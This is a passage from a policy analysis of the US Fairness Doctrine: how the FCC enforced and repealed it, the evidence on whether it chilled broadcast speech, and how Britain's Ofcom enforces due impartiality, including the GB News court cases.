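That is about one success in 1,700, but the comparison is misleading because 80% to 90% of the "complaints" were telephone calls, which had no effect unless the caller followed up with extensive documentation. Rowan puts the number of letters in an election year at 1,000 to 2,000, so between one in 170 and one in 330 succeeded. Once the FCC had asked a broadcaster to respond, the complainant's chance of success was about one in five.

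The FCC deliberately made it hard for complaints to succeed. Milton Gross, who ran the branch, told Rowan, "Of course we make it tough." The five-page form explained that if every complaint forced a station to prove its compliance, stations might avoid controversy and air only bland programmes. This was a sensible worry, but the FCC had told the Supreme Court in *Red Lion* that it was unfounded.

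### How the FCC judged balance

The FCC judged only whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith, not whether the agency would have made the same choices. It applied this standard even to a station's judgment of what counted as a controversial issue of public importance. In 1979, for example, it accepted NBC's view that husband beating was not one.

A complaint about motorcycle helmets shows how the FCC measured balance. In September 1979 the CBS programme *30 Minutes* aired an item of about ten minutes on motorcycle safety. Ed Armstrong, an engineer and an officer of the riders' organisation Abate, objected to its treatment of people who opposed compulsory helmets. CBS eventually offered to tape a 45-second reply, without promising to air it, and Armstrong refused. The FCC received the complaint in January 1980, wrote to CBS in September and ruled in April 1981, almost 19 months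 after the broadcast. It counted 30 seconds for helmets and 15 seconds against, and found no basis for calling CBS unreasonable.

Armstrong objected to the choice of speaker, not the amount of airtime. The programme's advocate for helmets was an engineer and former holder of the motorcycle speed record, while its opponent was an unnamed rider. In his letter to CBS, Armstrong complained that the programme let "a dummy" put the case against the helmet law. The FCC declined to judge the quality of the speakers because it thought that would intrude on editing.

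The FCC still had to make editorial judgments when it counted seconds, as Geller pointed out, because someone had to decide which seconds were for, against or neutral. The result also depended on what the staff counted. In a 1971 dispute over Esso commercials about the Alaska pipeline, the company's side had twice as much time on NBC as its opponents but was on the air almost five times as often. The FCC rejected the complaint, and the commissioners disagreed about how to calculate the balance.

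The 1980 complaint against KKHI, the San Francisco radio station with the rent control advertisements, took only 19 days from the FCC's first letter to the station's final answer. It moved quickly because paid spots are easy to count, and the approaching vote probably helped. The opposing campaign said that KKHI had ignored its letter of 22 April and that the operations manager had been abusive on the telephone and hung up. KKHI replied that it had never received the letter and that the campaign's representative had been the abusive one.

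The FCC did not base its second letter on that dispute. One of its objections was that KKHI had not said how much news coverage it would give the opponents. The station had wanted proof that the campaign could not afford to pay, because the campaign had bought a lot of print advertising. KKHI gave it the free spots anyway and also aired a local newspaper editor's 30-second comment against the ballot measure.

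### What a violation cost

A station that lost a fairness case usually received a letter of admonition, which the FCC put in the station's file, or a request to explain how it would comply. The FCC could go further by renewing the station's licence for only a short term, refusing to renew it or revoking it. It imposed fines only in cases involving personal attacks.

A successful complaint did not always get the opposing side on the air. In October 1979 KLRN, a Texas station in a dispute over its own management, broadcast half an hour in which its staff answered questions and its critics could not make a statement. In May 1980 the FCC found a violation. KLRN offered the complainant a programme as a remedy, but its managers refused to appear on it, and the critics and reporters refused to take part without them. In January 1981 the FCC told the complainant to accept the offer within 30 days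 or it would consider the case closed.

### WLBT and the right to object

The FCC never revoked a licence solely because of Fairness Doctrine violations, but two stations lost theirs in cases where fairness was one of the charges. The first was WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. According to a 1955 complaint, it cut off a network programme on race relations during an appearance by the general counsel of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and showed a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". A 1957 complaint said that it had aired a pro-segregation programme and refused time for a reply. When the licence came up for renewal in 1958, the FCC called these isolated instances and renewed it for the usual three years. In 1962, when James Meredith tried to enrol as the first Black student at the University of Mississippi, WLBT's general manager urged white viewers on air to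 rally at the campus against him.

In 1964 the United Church of Christ, one of its local congregations and two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. Almost 45% of people in the station's main service area were Black, but the petitioners monitored a typical week of programmes and found that Black people appeared far less than others and were generally treated with disrespect.

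The FCC ruled that the petitioners had no standing, meaning no right to take part in the case as parties. Until then only people who faced economic loss or electrical interference with their own signal had standing, and the FCC said that viewers suffered no injury specific to them. It said it had considered the petitioners' claims anyway, and it thought the case was close. It renewed the licence for one year, on condition that WLBT comply strictly with the Fairness Doctrine and stop discriminating.

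In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the FCC's decision that a station's audience could not contest its licence renewal. Judge Warren Burger pointed out that the FCC would let an electronics manufacturer contest a licence because it competed with the station's owner in selling appliances. The FCC admitted that it could not monitor thousands of licensees. Rival stations could not be relied on to do so either, since an owner might be happy to have a weak competitor. The court therefore held that responsible representatives of the audience must be able to contest a renewal. It suggested churches, unions and civic associations, and let the FCC make rules to limit their number.

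The court also rejected the one-year renewal. WLBT had denied every charge, so the FCC had no promise of reform to rely on. The judge wrote that the FCC had chosen "to post the Wolf to guard the Sheep". The FCC then admitted the petitioners and held a hearing, but it still let the station keep its licence. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), 14 years after the first complaint.

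### WXUR and the broken promises

WXUR, a radio station in Media, Pennsylvania, lost its licence partly because of what its owners had told the FCC when they bought it. The Faith Theological Seminary agreed to buy the station in 1964. Its board president was Carl McIntire, a minister whose radio programme had just lost its local outlet. About fifteen community groups objected, fearing that he would allow only his own views on the air. The FCC approved the sale without a hearing because the seminary promised to comply with the Fairness Doctrine and to broadcast a Sunday interfaith discussion.

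According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972), within ten days of taking over, the new owners replaced several of the promised programmes with seven that consisted almost entirely of commentary on controversial issues. The manager admitted that he had started arranging this as soon as the FCC approved the sale. The interfaith discussion did not air for seven months, and then consisted of people from the seminary interviewing one another.

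Listeners' groups and the FCC's staff relied on fifteen days of monitored broadcasts. On several issues WXUR had aired only one side, except for an insignificant amount from the other side on one issue. The host of a call-in programme had cut off and insulted people who disagreed with him. The station had broadcast personal attacks without notifying the targets, and it had no system for finding out when this happened.

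The hearing examiner still favoured the station, because he thought its small staff excused its failings and other stations in the Philadelphia area supplied the missing views. The FCC overruled him in 1970 and refused renewal. In 1972 the court upheld the refusal, with one of the three judges dissenting. It held that a station had to meet the doctrine in its own programmes, regardless of what other stations aired. It also said that the owners' misrepresentations alone would have justified the decision. The case therefore doesn't show that an honest owner would have lost its licence for unbalanced programming alone.

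### What worked and what did not

The doctrine worked best in negotiations that never reached an FCC ruling. Andrew Schwartzman ran the Media Access Project, a law firm that represented groups seeking airtime. He said that 90% to 95% of the serious inquiries the firm received ended satisfactorily without going to the FCC. He had an interest in saying so, but Rowan's interviews with broadcasters also suggest that stations often gave away time, partly because it cost less than defending a complaint.

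In late 1981 an electric company in Missouri began running advertisements for nuclear power. The Yes Committee, a group opposed to new plants, asked St. Louis stations for time to reply. Four radio stations gave it about one free spot for every four paid ones. Two television stations resisted, and after the FCC wrote to them, one agreed to 50 free one-minute spots. The FCC decided in favour of the other station in December 1982, after the election. In California that year, supporters of a ballot measure to restrict handguns obtained free time on 70 radio and 10 television stations. One of their organisers valued the time at $40,000 to $50,000, and said that groups with an interest in gun sales had spent more than $700,000 opposing the measure.

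In cases like these, the duty to air contrasting views did roughly what the FCC intended. One side had paid for advertisements that anyone could count, a vote was coming, and an organised group with legal advice asked to reply. People complaining on their own had almost no chance. In 1981, only three individuals took a complaint as far as a ruling, and all three were lawyers. The FCC issued 30 fairness rulings that year and decided 27 for the broadcaster. The other three rulings concerned stations that had not properly identified who paid for a programme or advertisement, and none rested on imbalance alone.

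The duty to cover public issues was the least effective part of the doctrine. The FCC only once insisted that a station cover a specific issue, which was strip mining in a mining state. The scholar Bill Chamberlin accused the commission of misleading the public by calling this duty the most important one while "making no effort to enforce compliance". Stations had a reason to avoid controversy, because covering it might require them to give away time for a reply and ignoring it carried almost no risk. A cautious owner could air music, game shows and very little about public affairs.

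## Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and its effect on debate

In 1974 the FCC rejected the charge that the Fairness Doctrine made stations avoid controversy, and said it had seen "no credible evidence" that its policies reduced the volume or quality of coverage. In August 1985 it concluded the opposite, and two years later it stopped enforcing the doctrine. Opponents of balance rules for social media make the same charge today, so the quality of the FCC's evidence and what stations did after the rule ended both matter to the current debate.

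### The case for a chilling effect

The FCC began its review of the doctrine in May 1984, and more than a hundred parties filed formal comments. Within two months of the review's start, the Supreme Court repeated that it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced speech, so the agency knew its findings could affect that precedent. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, had already co-written an article calling for a market approach to broadcasting, and the Court named him among the critics who thought the scarcity rationale was obsolete.

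The FCC based its argument for repeal on a mismatch between the doctrine's two duties. The agency hardly enforced the duty to cover controversial issues, but the duty to air contrasting views could require a station to give away airtime. A station could therefore comply at the lowest cost by airing as little controversy as the rules allowed. Any rule that burdens a company only when it carries controversial material creates the same incentive. A company that runs a ranking system could respond by lowering the scores of all political posts.

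In *Broadcast Localism and the Lessons of the Fairness Doctrine*, Samples (2009) identifies three kinds of cost to stations: lawyers and staff to answer complaints, airtime they could have sold, and a small risk of losing the licence on which their whole value depended. The cost of that risk can be estimated as the chance of losing the licence times the value of the company. For example, a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of losing a $50 million station comes to $5,000, which is less than the legal fees for a serious complaint. The FCC thought that owners feared the loss more than such odds would justify.

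Its main example of the legal costs was KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington. In September 1971 a complainant accused the station of one-sided coverage of a bond issue for Expo-74, an international exposition. The FCC sent investigators for four days and cleared the station in May 1973, more than 20 months after the complaint. KREM-TV spent at least $20,000 on lawyers, while Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. The president, vice-president, station manager and six news staff spent a total of 481 hours on the case, or about twelve working weeks for one person.

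NBC's case lasted longer, at four years, and cost the network about $100,000. The FCC had ruled that NBC's documentary *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, which covered abuses in private pension plans and won four awards, presented only one side. An appeals court reversed the FCC, then vacated its own decision because Congress had meanwhile passed a pensions law that made the dispute moot.

Both broadcasters aired their programmes and paid afterwards. The two cases show what a complaint could cost, but any deterrent effect on other stations has to be inferred. The cases were also unusual, since the FCC asked broadcasters to answer only a tiny share of the complaints it received. Samples quotes figures for 1981 of $20,000 or more for a small broadcaster and over $100,000 for a network, but these are so close to the two broadcasters' bills that they probably aren't independent evidence.

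The FCC relied on broadcasters' testimony for the deterrent effect itself. Dan Rather of CBS recalled moving as a young reporter from print to a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper. The newspaper's journalists did not worry about the FCC, while those at the station discussed what it might think of a report. Other witnesses described particular decisions:

- A radio manager in Southern California cancelled a series on religious cults after work on it had begun, because of the likely cost of defending a complaint.
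- A Nebraska television manager dropped a series of announcements about inflation to avoid having to air opposing ones.
- A Houston television station interviewed a former city official about police pay and cut his remarks on firefighters' pay.
- Meredith Corporation, a station owner that was then fighting a fairness ruling, said that one of its stations had turned down a paid programme on the nuclear arms race.

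Some of the most persuasive evidence came from groups that wanted to keep the doctrine. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners obtain airtime, described a coalition that supported deposits on drink containers in California. The coalition wrote to all 500 stations in the state asking for free time to answer the beverage industry's advertisements, and urged them to avoid having to provide it by refusing to sell the industry any time. Fewer than a third sold the industry time. In Miami, ten stations refused the tobacco industry's advertisements after an anti-smoking group warned them it would ask for time. The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass manufacturers, which both supported the doctrine, also reported that stations had refused their advertisements on ballot measures.

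These witnesses had no reason to exaggerate the harm. But the speech they describe is paid campaign advertising, most of it from the side with more money. When stations refused the beverage industry's spots, voters may have seen a less lopsided campaign, or just less campaigning. The refusals aren't evidence that news departments dropped stories.

### Witnesses with an interest

Broadcasters wanted the FCC to abolish the Fairness Doctrine, and they supplied most of the evidence against it. Their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters, contributed the most, with 45 accounts from stations. Critics called these accounts self-serving, too few to represent an industry with thousands of stations, and in some cases anonymous.

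The FCC gave three reasons for crediting broadcasters' testimony about the chilling effect despite their self-interest. A chilling effect is a state of mind, so the people who experience it are the best witnesses. A broadcaster who admits to avoiding controversy risks embarrassment and trouble with the regulator, which makes the admission more credible. And everyone who files comments has an interest in the outcome, so the FCC could never decide anything if it ignored interested parties.

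I find the second reply the weakest, because the agency hearing these admissions had already announced its doubts about the rule, and broadcasters stood to gain a great deal from its repeal. The first is reasonable but limited, because a manager knows why he cancelled a programme but can't know whether the doctrine reduced controversial programming across the industry.

Black Citizens for a Fair Media, a group that defended the doctrine, discounted more than half of the association's examples. By its count, nine showed only hostility to the rule, five showed no change in what a station did, eleven described a complaint that did not lead a station to stay silent, and six were cases where the public had heard more because of the doctrine. The FCC never answered this analysis directly. It also conceded that it had never measured the doctrine's effect on coverage, so its confident statement in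 1974 was no better supported than the one in 1985.

### How the rule ended

The FCC left the doctrine's fate to Congress in 1985, but a case from Syracuse, New York, forced the agency to decide.

In the summer of 1982, Meredith's television station WTVH ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear power plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had heard nothing from the other side. In December 1984 the FCC agreed and gave the station 20 days to explain how it would comply. Meredith replied that the doctrine violated the First Amendment. The FCC had by then published its own doubts about the doctrine's constitutionality, but it refused to decide the question and left its ruling against Meredith in place.

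In 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in a separate case, that Congress had not made the doctrine a statutory duty, which left the FCC free to drop it. The same court heard Meredith's appeal in January 1987. Silberman (1987), who wrote the court's opinion, recounts that the FCC argued Meredith had suffered no injury and had no right to sue. The court disagreed and told the FCC to answer the constitutional objection, unless it decided to abandon the doctrine as bad policy. FCC commissioner James Quello later quoted the court's warning that commissioners who enforced a policy they believed unconstitutional might be violating their oath of office.

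Congress first passed a bill that would have put the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it on 19 June 1987. In *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Fairness in Broadcasting Bill*, Reagan (1987) called federal supervision of journalists' editorial judgment "unthinkable" in any medium except broadcasting, and relied on the FCC's finding that the doctrine defeated its own purpose. He also argued that the First Amendment aims for varied debate across all media together and doesn't require it of any single outlet.

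In August 1987 the FCC ruled for Meredith and declared the doctrine unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1987) reported that Dennis Patrick, who had succeeded Fowler as chairman, then tried to visit three leading members of Congress to make peace, but none of them would meet him.

The Peace Council appealed, and in *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC on policy grounds without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The judges asked only whether the agency had considered the evidence rationally, and they gave its predictions great deference. On the claim that the doctrine had reduced coverage overall, they wrote, "We are frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way." Nobody had explained how to measure the quality of coverage, or how to weigh the replies that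 stations had aired against the programmes they had avoided.

The judges agreed with critics that the broadcasters' accounts were anecdotes and not a valid sample. But the doctrine had applied to every station since 1949, so there were no unregulated stations for comparison, and the critics had offered no better study. The court therefore relied heavily on the FCC's preference for less government involvement in editing. By then the 1985 evidence had supported a presidential veto, the FCC's 1987 order and a court judgment, though nobody had added a systematic measurement to it.

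The FCC also rejected a narrower rule. Henry Geller, its former general counsel, and Donna Lampert proposed that it review fairness only at licence renewal and act only against broadcasters who had shown malice. The agency replied that this would frighten stations more, because every complaint would be considered when their licence was at risk.

Chief Judge Patricia Wald agreed with her colleagues about the duty to air contrasting views but dissented on the duty to cover public issues, which the FCC had dropped at the same time. The FCC said that stations would cover controversy voluntarily once they no longer had to give away time for replies, and that a separate rule still required them to address community issues. Wald pointed out that a station could cover plenty of community issues while avoiding controversial ones. She also noted that the agency had identified no way that the coverage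 duty reduced programming, and called its repeal "deregulation running riot". Her objection is strong, because the chilling effect was supposed to come from the cost of replies. The FCC's best answer was that enforcing the duty would still have required officials to decide which issues were important and controversial.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials survived for another decade because the 1987 order had dealt only with the general doctrine, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Radio TV News Dir v. FCC*. Broadcasters had been asking the FCC to reconsider those rules since 1980. In 1998 the commissioners deadlocked, and two of them protested in the *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) that the rules had lost their legal basis more than ten years earlier. The court finally lost patience,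 and Magarian (2012) dates the formal repeal to November 2000.

The text of the Fairness Doctrine stayed in the rulebook until 2011, when the FCC removed it along with more than 80 other obsolete media rules. By then it had become a partisan symbol. Some Democrats in Congress had shown interest in reviving it after the 2006 and 2008 elections. Pickard cites Allison Perlman's finding that conservatives had successfully recast the doctrine as a liberal scheme to silence them. According to TV Technology's *Fairness Doctrine and Broadcast Flag Killed in Sweep*, FCC chairman Julius Genachowski, a Democrat, said the deletion would remove "an unnecessary distraction" and that the doctrine could chill free speech.

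### More talk on the radio

Repeal let researchers compare broadcasting with and without the doctrine, a comparison the judges had lacked. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, examined radio programming before and after 1987 and found a clear break in the trend around that year, when informational formats began to grow relative to others. A companion article, *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998), sets out the data.

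Hazlett and Sosa used the *Broadcasting and Cable Yearbook*, an industry directory that lists each station's principal formats. A principal format is one that a station airs for more than twenty hours a week, so a station can have several. They grouped the formats into music, information, religious, foreign-language and mixed. Information covered news, talk, news/talk and public affairs. The last column below combines the remaining three groups and was calculated by subtraction.

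| Band and year | Music | Information | Religious, foreign-language and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM, 1975 | 90.8% | 4.29% | 4.9% |
| AM, 1995 | 51.7% | 27.60% | 20.7% |
| FM, 1975 | 89.8% | 4.64% | 5.6% |
| FM, 1995 | 79.6% | 7.39% | 13.0% |

Information programming gained 23.3 percentage points on AM over the twenty years, with 2.4 points coming in the twelve years before repeal and 20.9 after 1987. Hazlett and Sosa found that the change on AM after 1987 was statistically significant and concluded that the doctrine had been suppressing such programming.

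The most obvious rival explanation is that music was moving to FM, which has better sound. FM overtook AM in total listening in 1979, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. This explains why talk grew on AM in particular, but not why it grew after 1987, because AM stations had been losing listeners to FM for years before then and had hardly turned to talk.

Repeal applied to AM and FM at once, so FM provides a rough check on its effect. If the doctrine had been the main obstacle to talk, informational formats should have grown strongly on FM too, yet their share rose by less than three points. Hazlett and Sosa argue that poor sound matters less for speech, so AM stations had the most to gain from switching once the rule had gone. On this account, repeal allowed AM stations to switch, and competition from FM gave them a reason to. The share may understate growth on FM, however,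 because the number of FM stations roughly doubled and the number of informational formats may therefore have tripled. The *Yearbook* also changed how it reported FM formats, which is why Hazlett and Sosa confined their statistical test to AM.

The last column of the table suggests another cause of AM's shift. Religious, foreign-language and mixed formats grew more than fourfold on AM and gained almost 16 points. Repeal may have helped some religious stations, but it offered little to a station that switched to Spanish-language music. AM owners were evidently looking for any audience that FM stations had not already taken.

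Satellite distribution is harder to rule out. The 1998 article does not discuss it, though by the late 1980s a producer could send one programme to hundreds of stations by satellite. Rush Limbaugh's talk show went national in August 1988, and a struggling AM station could fill three hours a day with it at very little cost. Annual counts of formats can't separate the effect of repeal from that of a change a year later. The two probably reinforced each other, because under the old rule a station that aired three hours a day of one man's opinions would have had to make room for other views elsewhere in its schedule.

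In 1981, before it repealed the doctrine, the FCC dropped its guidelines that AM stations should devote 8% of their time to non-entertainment programmes and FM stations 6%, along with the requirement to survey community leaders about local issues. Hazlett and Sosa report that this had little effect on the supply of informational programming, but their data could easily have missed an effect. For a station on the air around the clock, 8% is about 13 hours a week, well below the twenty hours that count as a principal format. A music station could therefore have cancelled all its news and discussion programmes without changing its *Yearbook* listing.

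The same gap affects the result for 1987. The counts include stations that switched to a talk format but miss any that dropped a weekly public affairs hour. They also leave out television, which the doctrine had covered too. Few scholars have tried to fill the gap, and most of the representative studies that Pickard lists concern the doctrine's law, politics and rhetoric. Repeal probably helped talk grow on AM radio, though nobody has isolated by how much, and its effect on public affairs programmes elsewhere remains largely unmeasured.

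### More varied talk

A station's listed format does not show whose opinions it airs. If two country music stations switch to the same syndicated host, the number of stations with informational formats rises by two, but they add only one point of view. Samples cites a study by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which found that conservatives dominated talk radio. He does not dispute the finding, but he objects to the idea that government should correct the imbalance.

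Whether one-sided programming reduces variety depends on whether variety is measured within a station or across all the stations in a city. A station that broadcasts one host after another from the same side offers its listeners less variety than the Fairness Doctrine required. Across a city's stations, the same hosts may add views that were missing before. In 1985 the FCC measured across stations. It found that 96% of households with television could receive at least five broadcast channels in 1984, up from 83% in 1972, and that 64% could receive nine or more, up from 21%. More channels make variety possible, but these figures don't show that the channels differed in their coverage of public issues.

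The FCC also argued that the doctrine had narrowed the range of opinion. Stations had to make room only for "major" or "significant" views, so officials reviewing a complaint had to judge which opinions qualified. The stations in danger of losing their licences had often aired far more controversy than most. The FCC cited WXUR, the Pennsylvania station it had closed, as an example of this harm. Judge David Bazelon, who dissented in that case, had written that the station offered a viewpoint otherwise unheard in the Philadelphia area.

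The FCC also put WLBT, the segregationist station in Mississippi, on the same list. The United Church of Christ, which had challenged WLBT's licence, told the FCC that if the doctrine had moderated the abuses of extreme right-wing broadcasters in the 1960s, it had served its purpose. The FCC answered that using the doctrine to suppress any view, however abhorrent, defeated that purpose. But the case against WLBT was that it had kept Black people and their views off the air, so the views it silenced count in favour of the doctrine.

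Many people listened to the new programmes. In a 1993 Times Mirror Center survey, one in six American adults said they regularly listened to phone-in shows about current events, issues and politics. Neither this figure nor a count of formats shows whether listeners became better informed.

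## How Britain enforces due impartiality

Britain still has the kind of rule that the FCC abandoned in 1987. On 4 December 2026 the High Court in London upheld a £100,000 fine that Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, had imposed on GB News, a news channel launched in 2021. The channel had given the prime minister an hour of television in an election year without including enough opposing views. Twenty-one months earlier the same judge had thrown out two other findings against the channel, holding Ofcom to the exact wording of its rules. In the 2026 case she accepted Ofcom's judgment about the programme.

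### From the Act to the decision

Parliament set the basic duties in the Communications Act 2003. Section 319 requires Ofcom to set standards for television and radio, partly so that news is "presented with due impartiality". Section 320 extends the requirement to any programme about political or industrial controversy or current public policy. The company running a channel must keep its own opinions on these matters off the air, much as American stations had to before 1949. It must also preserve due impartiality on them, but can usually do this over a series of programmes. For "major" matters, the Act requires Ofcom to write rules that treat each matter separately. Local radio stations have a lighter duty to avoid giving undue prominence to particular people's views.

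Ofcom turned these duties into its Broadcasting Code and publishes guidance on how it interprets the Code. It also rules on individual programmes, and broadcasters study these decisions to predict later ones. Each decision must be consistent with the guidance, the Code and the Act. Only Parliament can change the Act, but Ofcom can change the Code after a public consultation and revise the guidance more easily still.

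The Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". A broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time or include every argument. The balance required depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, and what the audience expects. A report on the anniversary of a moon landing doesn't have to include the view that it was faked, but a report on a disputed tax plan has to give its opponents' views substantial weight. The word "due" makes the rule workable across very different programmes, but it makes the result harder to predict.

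| Rule | What it covers | What the broadcaster must do | Where it must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | News in any form, on any subject | Report with due accuracy and present with due impartiality | In the news itself, judged in context |
| 5.3 | News programmes | Use no politician as newsreader, interviewer or reporter, unless an exceptional reason justifies it | In the programme |
| 5.5 | Political or industrial controversy and current public policy | Preserve due impartiality | In one programme or across a series |
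| 5.11 | Major matters of the same kinds | Preserve due impartiality | In each programme, or in clearly linked and timely ones |
| 5.12 | The same major matters | Include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight | As for 5.11 |

Rules 5.11 and 5.12 work together, because Ofcom judges a channel's impartiality on a major matter by the range of views it broadcasts. Outside news programmes, presenters may express their own opinions if the channel adequately represents the alternatives. Sitting politicians may also host current affairs programmes outside election periods.

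### RT and the case for limiting speech

The High Court considered whether the rules are compatible with free speech in a case about RT, a channel funded by the Russian state. Ofcom had fined RT £200,000 for breaches in seven programmes aired over six weeks in 2018, mostly about the nerve agent attack in Salisbury and the war in Syria. RT relied on Article 10 of the European Convention, which requires any restriction on speech to be prescribed by law and necessary. It also argued that Ofcom should have taken into account what viewers had already heard on other channels.

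The court rejected RT's challenge in March 2020. *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (Barnett, 2026) reports the court's view that exempting a channel from the duty even once would "severely harm the quality of political discourse". Because this argument depends on the quality of public debate, it would still hold if frequencies were unlimited. Severe harm from a single programme would be hard to prove, but courts applying Article 10 allow Parliament some latitude in such predictions. The court's answer on other channels matches the American ruling against WXUR, which had to meet the Fairness Doctrine in its own programmes whatever other Philadelphia stations aired.

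### From complaint to fine

Most cases start with a complaint, and Ofcom asks much less of complainants than the FCC did. A viewer only has to identify the programme and say what was wrong with it. Television channels must keep recordings for 60 days, so Ofcom can obtain the programme and watch it. If Ofcom sees a possible breach, it opens an investigation, asks the channel to comment, sends the channel a preliminary view and then publishes a decision.

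Most breaches have no consequence beyond an entry on the channel's compliance record. If a breach is serious, deliberate, reckless or repeated, Ofcom can start a second procedure in which a separate panel considers a penalty. Prolific North's *GB News to challenge Ofcom Rishi Sunak ‘People’s Forum’ impartiality ruling* lists penalties ranging from an instruction not to repeat the material to on-air corrections, fines and loss of the licence. A fine on a television channel can reach £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater.

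On 12 February 2024, GB News broadcast an hour-long programme in which a studio audience of a hundred undecided voters questioned Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. A polling company chose the audience, and GB News said that neither the channel nor Sunak knew the questions beforehand. Ofcom received 547 complaints, some of which compared the programme to a party political broadcast.

Several questions were hostile. One person asked why Sunak was so adamant about sending asylum seekers to Rwanda when the plan wasn't working, and another accused the government of abandoning people injured by Covid vaccines. But the audience couldn't respond to his answers. The presenter, Stephen Dixon, said he was "not meant to really interject" and then asked how the Rwanda bill would get through Parliament. Sunak said that was a question for the Labour Party, and Dixon promised not to ask anything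 else.

In its *People's Forum* decision, published in May 2024, Ofcom accepted the format in principle but found that the programme breached Rules 5.11 and 5.12. It called the breach serious and repeated. Nobody meaningfully challenged Sunak's answers or the policies he promised if he won the election. He also criticised Labour, but the programme didn't include Labour's position. GB News had invited the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, to a similar event, but it couldn't rely on that event to supply the missing views because it had no agreed programme for Dixon to mention on air.

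The FCC would probably have handled this complaint differently. In the motorcycle helmet case, it counted the seconds given to each side and declined to judge how well either had argued. Ofcom considered whether anyone had challenged what Sunak said, which can't be determined by counting seconds. Ofcom's approach fits the purpose of the rule better, but it requires officials to judge how much challenge a prime minister should face.

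Sunak called the general election two days after the decision, and Ofcom put off the penalty until after the vote. In October 2024 Ofcom imposed the fine and ordered GB News to broadcast a statement of the regulator's findings, but delayed enforcing both until the court case ended. The Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction* reports that Ofcom's barrister described the breach as the channel's twelfth since March 2023.

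### The court rejects Ofcom's reading

Ofcom made five of those twelve findings on 18 March 2024, when it ruled in *Politicians acting as newsreaders, news interviewers or news reporters* (2024) on GB News programmes in which politicians had delivered news. Two of the programmes were editions of a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, and the other three featured the Conservative MPs Esther McVey and Philip Davies. GB News took the Rees-Mogg decisions to court.

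According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025), in the May 2023 programme Rees-Mogg read a 53-second summary of breaking news about a civil case against Donald Trump. In June he presented news of the fatal attacks in Nottingham and spoke to a correspondent for about three and a half minutes. Ofcom reasoned that he had acted as a newsreader, which breached Rule 5.3, and that news read by a politician isn't duly impartial, which breached Rule 5.1.

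On 28 February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both decisions. CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News' judicial review* sets out her reasoning. Rule 5.3 refers to "news programmes", and a programme can't be both a news programme and a current affairs programme. Rees-Mogg's show was current affairs, so the rule didn't apply to it. RadioToday's *GB News wins judicial review against Ofcom following broadcasting breaches* quotes her as saying that extending the rule to news content in any programme, as Ofcom had done, "does violence to the wording".

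Rule 5.1 did apply, but it required Ofcom to look at the whole context. According to *Christopher Knight and David Glen in GB News / Ofcom Judicial Review*, a note from 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel in the case, the fact that the presenter was a politician was relevant but not enough on its own. The judge also thought Ofcom's approach probably failed the first part of the Article 10 test, which requires a restriction to be prescribed by law, because neither the rule nor the guidance would have led a broadcaster to expect it. RT had lost on whether an impartiality rule was necessary, whereas GB News won because Ofcom had enforced a restriction that was not in its written rules.

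Ofcom had never lost such a case before, according to BBC News' *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*. The judge sent the two decisions back for reconsideration without expressing a view on the outcome, and Ofcom (2025) decided not to reinvestigate. In March it also withdrew the three McVey and Davies decisions, removing five of the twelve breaches in total from GB News's record. Ofcom also dropped six open investigations into politicians as presenters, according to IRIS Merlin, a European media law database.

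Ofcom gave up more than the narrow ruling required. The court had left it free to ask whether each segment was duly impartial in its context, but Ofcom chose not to. It may have doubted that it could win on those facts, since reading an official summary of an attack leaves little room for favouring a party.

### New guidance, same rule

Ofcom first tried to change the rule, proposing in May 2025 that politicians should not act as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in any type of programme without exceptional justification. Broadcasters objected that this would amount to a ban on politicians presenting anything. The trade publication Press Gazette quotes GB News's complaint that a politician would be unable to announce the death of a public figure.

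In October 2025 Ofcom left Rule 5.3 unchanged but rewrote the guidance (Antoniou, 2025, *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news*). When a sitting politician presents news inside another kind of programme, Ofcom will normally treat that as relevant under Rule 5.1, along with the nature of the story and the presenter's known position on it. In news programmes, an "exceptional" reason for using a politician now means something outside the broadcaster's control that it could not reasonably have foreseen, such as a security lockdown that leaves a visiting MP as the only person in the studio. Channels that regularly use politicians must have a backup, such as another presenter on call.

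The revision took less than eight months and needed no legislation, an advantage of keeping the detail out of the Act. But guidance can only explain a rule, so after the judgment Ofcom could not use it to restore the broad ban it thought it already had.

### The court upholds the fine

Collins Rice also heard the Sunak case. GB News argued that the programme was the first in a series with different party leaders, and that Labour had put its appearance on hold when Ofcom announced its investigation. If so, Ofcom had helped cause the imbalance it then punished. The channel's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, still maintains that Ofcom acted too early and disrupted "well-advanced arrangements", in a statement reproduced in *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026).

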